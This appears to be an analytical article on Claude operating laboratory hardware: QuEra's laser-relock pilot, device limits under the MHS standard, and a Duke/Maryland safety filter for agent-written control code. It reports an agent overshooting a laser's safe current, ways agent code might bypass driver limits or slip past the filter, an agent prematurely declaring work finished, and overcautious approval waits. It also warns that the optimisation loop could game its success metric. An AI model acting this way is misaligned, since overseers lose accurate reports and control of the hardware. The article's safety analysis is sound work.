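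Asking Claude to plan first didn't help much either. In six runs, it had to write a safety protocol before starting, and the protocols were sensible. A typical one called for starting at zero and taking smaller steps as the light grew brighter. But Claude's first step was then 20 to 100 milliamps, which was already above the threshold.

Only one run properly succeeded. Its prompt stated that such diodes usually have thresholds of 5 to 20 milliamps, that the supply should be at 5 volts, and that a brightness above 0.5 milliwatts probably meant lasing. It also stated that an underestimate was better than an accident. Claude raised the current in steps of 1 milliamp, then 0.5, then 0.3. It stopped at 11.8 milliamps, where the brightness was 0.385 milliwatts, and gave 10 milliamps as a safe lower bound.

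The physicist concludes that specific numbers work better than general warnings, which is plausible but based on one success. In another run, the prompt included the voltage and the 0.5-milliwatt cutoff but not the usual range of thresholds, and Claude made the diode lase three times. Newer models may also do better than Opus 4.5.

The case for a limit outside the model is stronger, because such a limit doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions. The control software gave Claude a range of 0 to 5 amps. If the power supply had been limited to 5 milliamps, the diode would not have lased in any of the runs. Claude could not have measured the threshold precisely, but it could have reported a safe lower bound. Setting that limit would still have required someone to know that 5 milliamps was safe.

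### Limits at the device

MHS lets a device declare bounds, interlocks and emergency stops. A bound is a range that a value must stay within, such as the voltages a piezo can take. An interlock is a condition that must hold before something can happen, such as the laboratory door being closed before a shutter can open. An emergency stop halts the equipment at once, whatever any program is doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer that limits the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm.

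According to QuEra's technical account, MHS enforces these limits at the hardware interface, independently of the model. If so, MHS will still block the same commands if the model misreads an instrument, forgets an instruction or reads a misleading line in a log file.

QuEra's press release makes a slightly weaker claim, that agents work within the limits "by default", which leaves open whether someone can switch the limits off. It is also unclear whether "the hardware interface" means a circuit inside the device or the MHS driver, which is software. If it is the driver, the limits apply only to commands that go through it. Claude can write and run code, and code on the same computer might be able to send commands to the laser through the manufacturer's own software instead. QuEra does not report this happening, but a laboratory that copied the set-up would need to block that route.

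The limits also have to be correct. If someone describes a device wrongly in its tags, a limit may be too loose. A command can also stay within every limit and still be a bad idea, such as one that locks the laser to the wrong mode.

Genentech ran into a similar problem when it used MHS to measure protein in liquid samples. Bubbles caused an error, and Claude first tried again in the same well (a small container for one sample), which stirred up more bubbles. A limit on pumping speed or arm position would not have prevented this. Genentech's staff had to explain to Claude that the cause was physical and that it should move to a clean well.

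### Carnegie Mellon's six faults

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the only published test of MHS's protections, which noze describes in detail. They connected a liquid dispenser, a plate reader that measures samples, a robot arm and several cameras, spread over three computers. The plate reader had no programming interface, only on-screen controls. Writing all the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation.

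The researchers then created six faults:

- a missing sample plate
- a plate turned the wrong way round
- a plate reader that was already busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that didn't respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked the operation in all six cases before any device moved.

This result is good but narrow. All six faults were present before the work began, so a check at the start could catch them. They don't include a plate that slips while the arm is carrying it, or an agent that requests a setting outside its bounds. Six is also a small number. Even a system that misses a third of all faults would have about a 9% chance of catching six faults chosen at random.

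For a laser, the closest equivalents would be a disconnected wavemeter or a controller that doesn't respond. QuEra hasn't published a similar test for its testbed.

### A safety filter for trapped-ion experiments

Researchers at Duke University and the National Quantum Laboratory (QLab) at the University of Maryland tested device limits much more thoroughly, using their own system instead of MHS. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that ran experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The agent wrote its own programs for ARTIQ, a control system that times laboratory equipment to the nanosecond.

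The agent could reach the equipment only through a safety filter, which handled each program as follows.

1. The filter scans the program's text for forbidden operations, such as attempts to run other software on the host computer.
2. It runs the program on a simulator, which has software models in place of the real devices and records everything the program would do to them.
3. It compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the limits that a human operator has set for that device. One value over its limit blocks the whole program.
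4. If the program passes, the filter issues a token, which is a permission that works once and only for that exact request. Nothing reaches the equipment without a token.

Actions that could cause irreversible damage need a token from a person. The researchers also kept some equipment away from the agent altogether. The filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms. The filter makes its decisions without a language model, so the agent can't get a program approved by arguing for it.

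The team looked for weak points in the filter by running 1,932 programs through it, some written by a language model and some by hand. They also ran about 250 tests of its internal workings. The filter approved all 631 of the programs that were ordinary calibration routines. It rejected every attempt to exceed a limit through the operations it was designed to check, even when the excess built up gradually over many repetitions.

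Some programs got past the filter, and Wang and colleagues describe three remaining gaps. The text scan can miss a forbidden operation if the code expresses it in an unfamiliar way. The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of every device, so the real equipment may behave differently. And separate software can run the agent's files before the filter reviews them. The team plans to replace the list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones, which would block unfamiliar code by default.

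The paper is inconsistent about devices for which the operator has set no limits. In its description of the design, the filter blocks requests to these devices and refers them to a person, but the results table lists such requests as passing. Anyone who wants to use the filter should first find out which is correct, because it is easy to forget to set limits for a device.

The attacks took place on real control equipment at Maryland, but with no ions in the trap. The agent calibrated ions only at Duke, although QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* lists the Maryland trap among the "live trapped-ion experiments".

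The filter would not fully check a program like QuEra's recovery controller, which has to read the instruments and act on the readings. When a program measures something during a run, the simulator always returns the same result, such as no photons for a light detector. The filter therefore checks only one path through the program, and can't show that a program is safe if its actions depend on what it measures. Limits at the device avoid this problem because they apply to each command as it arrives, whichever path led to it. But they don't take later commands into account, so they could allow a series of commands that are harmless individually but damaging together. A laboratory with enough time could use both the filter and the device limits.

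In the Duke experiments, the agent also failed in a way that limits can't prevent. While trying to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines, it kept refining an approach that had stopped improving, and repeatedly declared the job finished too early. An operator had to redirect it. When the researchers later asked the same model the individual physics questions in a fresh session, it answered them correctly.

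### What Anthropic has not yet published

MHS is still in a research preview, and laboratories and manufacturers have to apply for access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) reports that Anthropic will develop safety features with these early users before a wider release, so the protections QuEra used may change.

Several companies are adding support for MHS, including Tecan for its liquid-handling machines, and Hugging Face and Amazon Web Services for their robotics software. MBF Bioscience is building a driver for ScanImage, which runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, is adding MHS to several products. None of the partners Anthropic names mainly makes lasers or wavemeters, so a laboratory repeating QuEra's work would probably have to write those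 drivers itself.

Anthropic plans to make the standard open source and to release safety findings from the preview at the same time. On 29 August 2026, noze found no public specification, official code repository, licence, written security model or tests for checking whether a driver follows the standard. Searches in early December also turned up no specification, licence or safety findings.

Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether an agent's code can bypass the driver, who is allowed to change a limit, or whether those changes are recorded. It is also unclear how MHS handles limits that involve several devices, such as the total power of several beams that hit the same mirror. European manufacturers may need some of these answers soon because the EU's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web.

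## Writing the recovery program

When Claude started work, QuEra already had a script for relocking the laser. Four specialists had written it: a laser engineer who knew how and why the lock fails, a software engineer to command the instruments, a designer for the recovery logic, and a tester to try that logic against real faults. According to QuEra, the script could handle only the failures that its authors had thought to list.

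The script copied the steps a person takes at the bench. Anthropic published a longer case study of the pilot, *Using MHS in quantum laser stabilization*, with its announcement. According to noze's summary of the case study, the old script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

An attempt takes about 150 seconds, much less than the 5 to 10 minutes an expert needs, but a failed attempt has to start again. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, the average time to a good lock would be 150 / 0.58, or about 260 seconds. In practice it would often take longer, because a fault the script had no steps for would probably make the second attempt fail too, and the expert would still have to drive to the lab.

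The 58% is only a rough baseline, because neither noze nor QuEra's technical account gives the number of attempts behind it or the mix of faults. The score would be much lower if most of the faults were mode hops than if most were blocked beams.

The sources also differ on how long the script took to write. QuEra's technical account says roughly two to three weeks, while noze says several months. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out the conflict and attributes the longer figure to Anthropic's announcement. Both figures could be true if a few weeks of work were spread over several months, though neither company says so.

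Four people working full time for two to three weeks is 8 to 12 person-weeks, while four people working for three months is about 50. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from QuEra's own account, and a company announcing a success had little reason to understate the work that Claude was replacing.

### The development loop

QuEra gave Claude the same problem and let it experiment on the testbed. The work cycled through four jobs, and noze reports that each was done by a fresh instance of Claude, a new session that starts without the conversation from earlier ones.

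1. One instance proposes a way to make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Another writes the change into the script.
3. Another runs the script on the live laser and logs every step.
4. Another reads the log and decides what to change next.

Here is an example of one pass, with invented details. The log shows that the script always starts its scan of the piezo mirror at one end of the range, although the right resonance is usually near the middle. The first instance proposes starting from the last position that worked, and the second makes the edit. The third disturbs the laser ten times and runs the new version each time. The fourth finds that the average recovery is two seconds shorter, but that in three runs the mirror moved to its starting point so fast that the etalon lost its own lock. The next pass keeps the new starting point but moves the mirror there more slowly.

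noze doesn't explain why QuEra used fresh instances, but there are two likely benefits. A language model works from everything in its current session, and hundreds of laser logs would soon bury the useful parts. An instance that reads the log cold also hasn't just argued for the change it has to judge. The Duke trapped-ion agent, for one, reasoned better in a fresh session than in a long one. The disadvantage is that a fresh instance has only what earlier ones wrote down. If a lesson isn't in the script, the log or some other file, the next instance has to learn it again.

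The loop ran unattended overnight for hundreds of passes, and each improvement in recovery speed gave Claude more evidence per hour. If it completed 300 passes in 12 hours, for example, each pass took an average of 144 seconds. A single attempt with the old script took longer than that. Once recovery took 6 seconds, ten attempts fit into a minute, leaving more than a minute of each pass for the model to think.

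By morning, recovery in the development run took about six seconds and succeeded 96% of the time. If the old script had faced comparable faults, recovery was now 25 times faster and the failure rate had fallen from 42% to 4%. Claude was still changing the program in response to these results, so the 96% doesn't measure the finished controller's reliability. QuEra tested that separately, in the 700 timed trials.

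QuEra says the pilot took weeks to bring up, although "by morning" suggests one night's work. Those weeks presumably include connecting the instruments, setting the limits and getting the loop to run unattended. The pilot shows that Claude produced a far better program than the one QuEra had, but not that one night of Claude's time replaced two to three weeks of work by four people, because QuEra's account doesn't include the hours its engineers spent on the pilot.

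QuEra doesn't attribute the improvement to any special insight into lasers. The agent watched the same instruments as the human team and, in QuEra's words, "did nothing a person fundamentally could not do". Its advantage was the number of cases it could try. QuEra mentions hundreds, of three kinds:

- **Neighbouring modes.** The laser can fall into many wrong modes, and the way back differs from one to another.
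- **Stale calibrations.** A stored setting, such as the position at which the laser used to reach the target mode, may no longer be right.
- **Wrong-mode grabs.** The program finds a resonance and locks to it, but the laser is at the wrong wavelength.

An engineer could solve any one of these problems in an afternoon, but solving hundreds means repeatedly breaking the laser lock on purpose, watching what happens and changing a line of code. Few laboratories can spare a laser expert for that.

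### From a fixed sequence to a decision tree

According to noze, most of the gain came from changing the program's structure. The old script ran the same steps in the same order whatever had happened to the laser. Claude turned it into a decision tree, a program that checks conditions and chooses its next step based on the results.

The old script was weak because it copied the expert's movements but not the expert's judgement. An expert at the bench looks at the instruments between steps and skips whatever isn't needed.

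When a beam is blocked, the laser is usually still on the right mode, so the birefringent filter and the etalon don't need to move. A fixed sequence that sweeps them anyway wastes time and may push the laser off that mode, turning a mild fault into a severe one. Claude's version of the program adjusts only one or two controls if the frequency has barely moved.

Fewer steps also mean fewer chances to fail. Suppose that each step works 93% of the time. A sequence of eight such steps succeeds only 56% of the time, while a branch with two steps succeeds 86% of the time. If the program notices a failure and tries the two steps again, the figure rises to 98%. (These numbers are invented, and a second attempt helps this much only if the first failed by chance.)

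The controller reads the instruments, classifies the disturbance from the readings and runs the matching recovery. It also needs no information about the cause, and QuEra gives it none. Classifying by readings instead of by cause shortens the list of cases, because different causes often leave the laser in the same state. For example, a hand in the beam and a dropped wrench can both leave the laser on the right mode but slightly off frequency, and the same scan of the mirror fixes both.

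This partly solves the old script's problem with unlisted failures. The new controller is also a fixed program, so it still can't handle a laser state for which Claude wrote no suitable branch.

The Wisconsin group's program already based its actions on data from a wavemeter and a camera, and QuEra's specialists could presumably have added branches to their own script. The laborious part was finding out, for each state of this laser, which controls to move, how far, and in what order.

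### Two faults, step by step

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes the finished controller as a Python script. The outline below is a reconstruction that combines QuEra's description of the logic with the manual procedure for a mode hop. The limit of five attempts is invented.

```
# Reconstruction for illustration, not QuEra's code

repeat up to 5 times:
    switch the feedback off and clear its stored corrections
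    error = size of (measured wavelength - target wavelength)

    if error is too large for the etalon to correct:
        sweep the birefringent filter past its jump point
        ease it back and measure the error again

    if error is too large for the piezo to correct:
        sweep the etalon past its jump point
        ease it back and measure the error again

    if error is small enough for the piezo to correct:
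        scan the piezo slowly, looking for the cavity signal
        if the signal appears, switch the feedback on

    if the cavity signal shows a lock
       and the measured wavelength matches the target:
        report success and stop

report failure and call a person
```

QuEra's numbers are not public, so the two examples use those of the lasers described earlier. The wavelength is 800 nanometres. The piezo can move the frequency by about 1 gigahertz, which is 0.002 nanometres in wavelength, and the etalon's peaks are 19 gigahertz apart, which is 0.04 nanometres.

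A small disturbance might be someone's sleeve blocking the light to the cavity for a second. The feedback loses its signal and pushes the mirror out of position, which leaves the laser 300 megahertz off target. The program switches the feedback off, clears the stored corrections and reads the wavemeter. The error is 0.0006 nanometres, well within the piezo's range, so the program skips the filter and the etalon. It scans the piezo, finds the cavity signal and switches the feedback back on. The cavity signal is steady and the wavelength is right, so the program reports success. In QuEra's trials, recoveries from faults that left the wavelength unchanged took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds.

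If the sleeve is still blocking the light, the scan finds nothing and the program tries again. It keeps trying until the light comes back or it runs out of attempts and calls a person.

A burst of electrical noise tilts the etalon, and the laser makes a large hop to a mode 19 gigahertz away. The etalon's control then returns to its previous setting of 50, but the laser stays on the wrong mode until the control falls below 40, as in the earlier example.

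The wavemeter shows an error of 0.04 nanometres, which is about twenty times what the piezo can correct but within the etalon's range, so the program leaves the filter alone. It sweeps the etalon's control down to 38, where the laser jumps, and eases it back to 50. The error is now 0.0003 nanometres. The program then scans the piezo, switches on the feedback and checks both instruments, as it did for the blocked beam. QuEra's hardest cases, in which the wavelength had hopped a long way, took roughly 10 to 14 seconds.

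The program can also ease the control back too late, so that the laser jumps past the target to the next peak on the other side. The wavemeter again shows an error of 0.04 nanometres. In the reconstruction, the program then starts over and sweeps the etalon the other way instead of scanning the piezo and switching on the feedback. A fixed sequence that didn't check the wavemeter would have gone on to the scan and locked the laser at the wrong wavelength.

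### Why success requires two checks

The controller reports success only if the cavity signal confirms a lock and the absolute wavelength matches the target. Either check alone can be misleading.

A laser locked at the wrong wavelength still gives a perfect cavity signal. The wavemeter would catch this error, but it can't confirm a lock, because an inexpensive wavemeter gives the same reading for a locked laser as for an unlocked one drifting through the right wavelength.

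The double check probably mattered even more while Claude was writing the program. The loop selected for changes that made recovery faster and more frequent, so the program would get better at whatever counted as a recovery. Without the wavelength requirement, the easiest way to improve the score would have been to lock to the nearest resonance, whatever its wavelength. Claude could have reached six seconds that way with a program that often locked the laser at the wrong wavelength.

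Some errors could still pass both checks. If the wavemeter's calibration drifted by more than half the spacing between the cavity's resonances, a neighbouring resonance would appear closer to the target than the correct one. The laser could also lock to the cavity in the wrong beam pattern, at a frequency too close to the target for the wavemeter to distinguish. In its account, QuEra doesn't mention a camera like the Wisconsin group's, which would detect the wrong pattern, or say how often the team recalibrates the wavemeter.

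### What the engineers did

QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed the agent's steps, and decided what would count as proof. The wavelength requirement shows how much depended on that last decision. QuEra says the human role became more important during the pilot.

Evgeny Ostroumov, who was responsible for the laser side of the project, also gave Claude knowledge that it didn't get from the instruments. More than once, he stopped Claude from pursuing plausible but wrong ideas.

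QuEra gives no examples of such an error, but suppose that Claude lengthens a pause in the script at eleven in the evening, and recoveries become more reliable soon afterwards. Judging from the log, the longer pause seems to have helped. Someone who works in the building would know that people stop walking past the laser at about that time, which could also explain the improvement. Without that knowledge, Claude might spend the rest of the night adjusting a pause that has no effect.

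QuEra described this kind of risk six weeks before it announced the pilot, in *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* (2026), a post about how it uses AI coding agents on the software that controls its quantum computers. QuEra warned that an agent can confidently rewrite a calibration routine without knowing how fragile it is, and that the damage may not appear until an experiment gives a wrong result. It called "plausible-but-unverified" work the dangerous category.

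The company treats an agent like a capable new engineer who needs to learn how things work before getting access. The agent's instructions are in the same repository as the code. A general file lists the sensitive code, its owners, the actions that require a person's approval and the tests a change has to pass. Folders with code closer to the hardware have stricter rules, which apply automatically when an agent works there.

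An agent must also give evidence for its work by stating which commands it ran, what passed, what failed, what it didn't check and which lines it wrote. Some actions require a person, such as changing protected versions of the code directly. Agents must not trust instructions merely because they arrived in a web page or a support ticket.

The post describes a test that failed while QuEra was checking its new rules. The team ran the same test on the main version of the code, without the change, and it failed in the same way, so the change had not caused the failure. A development loop on a live laser needs this kind of comparison all the time. If version 212 of the script does worse than version 211, the cause may be the new code, or the laser may have warmed up. Running version 211 again would help to distinguish the two. It would also have shown that the pause in the example above was useless,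 because the older version would have improved after eleven as well.

The post doesn't mention the laser pilot, so it is evidence of QuEra's general approach, not of what happened on the testbed. The pilot let an agent operate hardware overnight, even though the post asks for extra caution near the hardware. QuEra could take that risk because the testbed was separate and its devices had limits.

Claude produced an ordinary program, so QuEra can apply its usual code review and tests before running the controller on a live machine. A reviewer can read each branch and check, for example, what happens if the wavemeter is disconnected. An agent that makes a new decision every time would be much harder to review.

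### Where Claude fell short

Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment. According to noze, QuEra said this was because the agent understood the set-up as a set of programs and not as a physical object.

The controller handles disturbances that someone can correct from a keyboard, such as a mirror in the wrong position or an etalon on the wrong peak. It can't tighten a loose connector or clean dust off a mirror, and the symptoms of such faults can be ambiguous. If less light reaches the cavity's detector, the cause might be a misaligned beam, a dirty mirror, a weak pump laser or a failing detector. Claude had only the readings, whereas a person can look along the beam with a viewing card, touch the cable or notice that someone has moved a box.

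An undetected hardware fault can also disrupt the development loop. If a connector works loose overnight, every later version of the script will fail, and an agent that treats the failures as coding errors will keep rewriting code that worked. QuEra doesn't say whether this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to have a person check the equipment before trusting the results of a night of repeated failures.

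Genentech had a similar experience with bubbles when its researchers asked Claude to find good pumping speeds for water and a protein solution. Claude settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the thicker protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable. It also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect the liquid.

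Bubbles were harder. They change the volume the pipette draws up, confuse the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical measurement. To an agent that sees only error codes, these effects can look like a software bug or a problem with the settings, so Claude changed the settings and retried in the same well until Genentech's staff stepped in.

Retrying is often the right thing to do after a failed operation, as *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes. But it works only if the failed attempt leaves everything as it was, and Claude didn't recognise that this one had made the sample worse. A badly judged laser sweep can likewise leave the laser further from its target than before. The controller avoids the worst of this by reading the instruments again before it decides what to do.

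After Genentech's staff explained the bubbles, Claude applied the lesson for the rest of the run. The team then wrote it into reusable instructions for handling liquids. A loop like QuEra's would need such written lessons because the next instance starts afresh.

Better sensors can help too. Tetsuwan Scientific, another company in the MHS preview, had a camera that detected bubbles in a tube. Its system correctly suggested spinning the tube in a centrifuge, but *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* adds that a person had to carry the sample there and back. A camera pointed at QuEra's laser table might reveal a blocked beam or a fallen cable, though someone would still have to move it.

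Claude's other weakness was the excessive caution described earlier. A nine-hour wait for approval would take as long as 225 passes at 144 seconds each. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* shares QuEra's preference for an overcautious agent but warns against requiring approval for every routine step. A person who receives dozens of harmless requests may start approving them without reading them.

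The post recommends approving a procedure and a budget in advance, so that the agent has to ask only before departing from them. For a laser, the engineers would have to decide before going home what the agent could do without approval. They might allow any etalon movement within the device's limits while the feedback is off, but require approval for a change in pump power. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction and asks the researcher whether to stop it. That arrangement suits daytime work, but at QuEra nobody was there at night to answer.

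## Testing the recovery program

QuEra tested the finished controller separately from the development runs, with no AI agent involved. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* (the web title of *Holding the Light*) describes 100 timed trials for each of seven classes of disturbance. In every trial, a disturbance knocked the laser out of lock, and the controller had to return it to the target wavelength with no information about what had happened.

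Withholding that information made the test more realistic, since nobody at a customer's site will tell the controller that a sleeve has blocked the beam. It also tested the part of the program that classifies the fault, because mistakes there would not have shown up if the controller had been given the class in advance.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recoveries in the timed trials | 695 of 700 (99.3%) |
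| Time when the wavelength was unchanged | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds |
| Time for the hardest faults | About 10 to 14 seconds |
| False reports of success | None |
| Mode hops that happened by themselves | 43 of 43 recovered |

### How much 700 trials can show

The controller failed in five of the 700 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 98.3% to 99.7%. A controller with a true rate of 98.3% would do this well in only about one in 40 tests of 700 trials. At its 58% success rate, the old script would have recovered about 406 of the 700. Luck can't explain a gap that large, although an easier set of faults could explain part of it.

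The score is also higher than the 96% from the overnight development run, though programs tend to do a little worse on a separate test than on the cases used to improve them. A controller with a true success rate of 96% would miss about 28 trials in 700, and its chance of missing five or fewer is less than one in ten million. So either the controller improved after that night or the test was easier. Improvement is the better explanation, because noze reports that the test used "the same randomised set of induced disturbances", apparently the set from the development run. The pilot lasted weeks, so Claude had time to keep working on the program.

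QuEra hasn't published the results by class, so we can't tell from the overall score whether one class did worse than the others. The five misses could have fallen in five different classes, each scoring 99%, or all in one class, which would have scored 95%. With only 100 trials, that class's true success rate could be as low as about 89%.

A weak class would matter because real faults don't arrive in equal numbers. Anthropic says in its announcement that the controller recovers the lock 99.3% of the time, but this average gives all seven classes of fault the same weight. Suppose the controller's true success rate is 95% for one class and 100% for the others. It would succeed 97.5% of the time at a site where the weak class makes up half of all faults, and 99.95% of the time at a site where it makes up 1%.

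### Five misses with one cause

QuEra attributes all five misses to a single condition of the rig, not to the software, and reports that the lock had returned before the next trial each time. The press release doesn't identify the condition, so it is hard to judge how much the misses should worry a customer.

Some rig faults would never affect a customer, such as a fault in the equipment QuEra used to create the disturbances. But a customer's machine also has a pump laser and connectors. If the laser weakens or a connector comes loose, the computer stops, and its user gains nothing from knowing that the code was correct. QuEra was therefore right to count the five as misses in its headline score, even though excluding them would have made the result 695 out of 695.

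A shared cause also makes the confidence interval above too narrow, because that interval assumes independent trials. Suppose the condition arose once, lasted several minutes and spoiled five trials. QuEra would then have only one episode from which to estimate a rate. The 95% interval for the average number of episodes in a test of this length would run from almost zero to about 5.6. At five misses per episode, the upper end means 28 misses, or a success rate of 96%.

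The laser was locked again between trials, which is some evidence against one long outage. But a new trial has to start from a locked laser, so it would be more informative to know how the lock was restored. If the controller relocked the laser on a second attempt, the five misses were short delays, but if someone had to fix something by hand, they were the kind of failure the project was supposed to eliminate.

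### The claim that the controller never reported a false success

According to QuEra, the controller never reported that it had recovered the laser when it hadn't. This may matter more to the user of a quantum computer than the success rate. After a false success, the computer keeps running with light at the wrong frequency instead of waiting for someone to check the laser, as it does when the controller reports a failure.

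The 700 trials are a weaker test of this claim than they seem. In 695 of them the laser was back on target at the end, so "success" was the correct report. In the other five, the controller should have reported the laser as unrecovered, and it did so each time. However, a program that gave the wrong report in as many as 45% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right.

The five cases may also have been easy. For instance, if the rig condition stopped light from reaching the cavity's detector, there was no signal that the program could mistake for a lock. A quiet, stable lock at the wrong wavelength is harder to recognize as a failure.

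The controller may have corrected many wrong modes during trials that ended well. Each time it caught one, read the wavemeter and started again, it passed the right kind of test. If it did this 200 times without an error, the true error rate would probably be below 1.5%. QuEra hasn't published how many times this happened, so the evidence for the claim could be anywhere from weak to very good.

A buyer could instead consider the rate per recovery. Zero false reports in 700 trials suggests a rate below about 0.4%, but only for a similar mix of faults. A site with more mode hops would also give the controller more chances to make an error.

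The people scoring the controller also need to know the laser's true state to tell whether a report is false. The press release doesn't name the instrument they used to measure it. If they used the same wavemeter that the controller reads, a calibration error would have misled both them and the controller, and they would have recorded a wrong lock as a success. A second, separately calibrated wavemeter would remove most of this doubt.

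### How much faster recovery became

QuEra compares the controller with an expert, who needs 5 to 10 minutes. The old script, which takes about 150 seconds per attempt, is also a useful comparison. The table shows each of these times divided by the controller's.

| Compared with | Hardest faults | Faults that left the wavelength unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| An expert at the laser | About 20 to 60 times faster | About 55 to 670 times faster |
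| One attempt with the old script | About 11 to 15 times faster | About 28 to 170 times faster |

The left-hand column gives the fairer comparison. An expert probably doesn't need ten minutes to deal with a beam that was blocked for a second, and QuEra already had automatic relocking for common disturbances. The comparison with the old script is rough in both columns, because the script's 150 seconds is a single figure for an unknown mix of faults.

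Speed matters less than one would expect from these ratios, because the rare failures take much longer to resolve than the recoveries. As a made-up example, suppose that every failed recovery means calling an expert, who takes 30 minutes to arrive and 10 minutes to fix the laser. With the controller, a typical fault takes about 6 seconds, and 5 faults in 700 take an extra 40 minutes. Averaged over all faults, the failures add 17 seconds, for a total of about 23 seconds.

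Halving the controller's failure rate would save almost 9 of those 23 seconds, while making it twice as fast would save 3. Under the same assumptions, the old script would average about 19 minutes per fault, nearly all of it spent waiting for the expert after the 42% of attempts that fail. The controller's average is about 50 times shorter, mostly because it fails less often.

This is also why the uncertainty in the success rate matters. At 98.3%, the bottom of the simple interval, the average would rise from 23 seconds to about 46. At 96%, it would be over 90 seconds.

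### Faults that nobody planned

The biggest weakness of the 700 trials is that QuEra's team chose and created the faults. If noze's description is right, they were also the same kinds of fault Claude had used to develop the program. In that case, the trials didn't test the program on new kinds of fault, even though the controller wasn't told which fault it faced.

Suppose the test equipment causes mode hops by shifting the etalon's control by a random amount between 5 and 15. A controller developed on hundreds of such shifts should cope with a new shift of 11. The trials would give no information about a shift of 30, or about a hop that happens while a sleeve is also blocking the beam.

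QuEra's strongest evidence for the controller comes from unplanned faults, which occurred in addition to the staged ones. During the weeks-long pilot in a working laboratory, the laser spontaneously hopped to another mode 43 times, and the controller restored the lock automatically every time.

Each of these 43 hops is better evidence than an induced fault because it came from a real disturbance to the laser. They are also the kind of fault that used to need an expert. If the old script's 58% success rate applied to them, its chance of recovering all 43 would have been less than one in ten billion.

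But with only 43 natural hops, a true failure rate of up to about 7% is hard to rule out, and that is several times the rate in the timed trials. A controller that failed on 7% of natural hops would still have about a 4% chance of handling all 43 without a failure. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 natural hops in a row without a failure, which could take months with a single laser.

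It is also unclear what performed the 43 recoveries. The press release says that "the AI agent recovered every time without help", while The Quantum Insider credits the controller. The technical account says only that recovery was automatic. The hops were spread over the pilot, and Claude was rewriting the program for part of that time, so earlier versions may have handled some of them. If so, the record is good evidence for the approach but weaker evidence for the version QuEra plans to install.

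### One laser, tested by its developer

All 700 trials used one laser, and more trials on it wouldn't show how the controller performs on another. Lasers of the same type can differ in how readily they hop, as the two in Wisconsin do, so the success rate on another laser could be higher or lower. If the controller's sweeps depend on positions that Claude measured on the testbed, someone will have to measure them again for each new laser.

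The test may not have covered much time either. The 695 successful recoveries took at most 14 seconds each, which adds up to less than three hours. QuEra would also have needed time to create the faults and let the laser settle, but the whole test could have fitted into a day or two. Stored settings can go out of date over a longer period, which such a short test might not reveal. The natural hops provide some evidence about longer periods because they were spread over the whole pilot, but the team was on hand during those weeks and could have readjusted the laser between hops.

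QuEra, which sells quantum computers, also designed and ran the test, decided what counted as success and published the result. No outside group has repeated the test. The figures still deserve to be taken seriously, partly because a plan of exactly 100 trials in each of seven classes leaves little room to stop when the score looks good. The company also counted the five misses, published the old script's poor record and described what Claude couldn't do. These details don't rule out the possibility that QuEra ran the test more than once or discarded trials.

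QuEra's strongest answer to all these doubts is that the controller doesn't report success when a repair has failed. It doesn't have to fix an unfamiliar fault on an unfamiliar laser, as long as it stops and calls someone. The site then loses some time, as it would have before the pilot, but nobody runs a calculation with a laser at the wrong frequency. How much a buyer can rely on this depends on how many wrong-mode locks the controller has rejected.

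### What a buyer should ask for

QuEra should first provide the results for each class of fault, because it must already have them. They should include the number of trials, the number of misses, and the longest recovery time as well as the average. If a class matters greatly at the buyer's site, 100 trials are too few, because it takes about 300 recoveries without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the true recovery rate is at least 99%. For the hardest faults, 300 recoveries would take at most 70 minutes, plus the time to set up each trial.

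*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* asks for the record of all trials, including any that a team excluded, with the types of failure and the amount of human help each one needed. For QuEra's controller, the logs would answer several specific questions:

- How many times did the controller lock to a wrong mode and reject it?
- Did the five misses happen close together, and what restored the lock after each one?
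- Which version of the program handled each of the 43 natural hops, and was an agent running at the time?
- When did someone last calibrate the wavemeter?

The buyer should also ask for a test on a machine that holds atoms. This would reveal a laser locked to the wrong beam pattern, an error that the wavemeter and the cavity signal can both miss. If that error left the laser 50 megahertz from its target frequency, a pulse at Aquila's maximum drive strength would excite at most one atom in 400. With the correct lock, the same pulse would excite nearly all the atoms, provided they were far enough apart to avoid the Rydberg blockade. The camera would show the difference in a single run.

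Detecting an error of a few kilohertz would take a more sensitive test than a single pulse, which would look almost normal. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that the JILA physicists ran long strings of gates on 3,000 qubits after their atoms exposed a noise problem that their instruments had missed. "Atomic measurement should have the final word," said Max Frankel, a graduate student in the group, about their model of the laser's noise. QuEra could run a string of gates, break the lock on purpose, let the controller recover it and run the same gates again. If repeated tests showed more gate errors after the recovery, the recovery would be at fault even if the wavemeter and the cavity signal looked right.

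## Tuning the lock for lower noise

The recovery controller relocks a laser but doesn't improve the lock itself. On QuEra's testbed, the laser's frequency jittered around the target even during lock, and the lock dropped out about 1.6 times an hour. After the recovery work, QuEra had Claude look for better feedback settings.

### How a locked laser can spoil a gate

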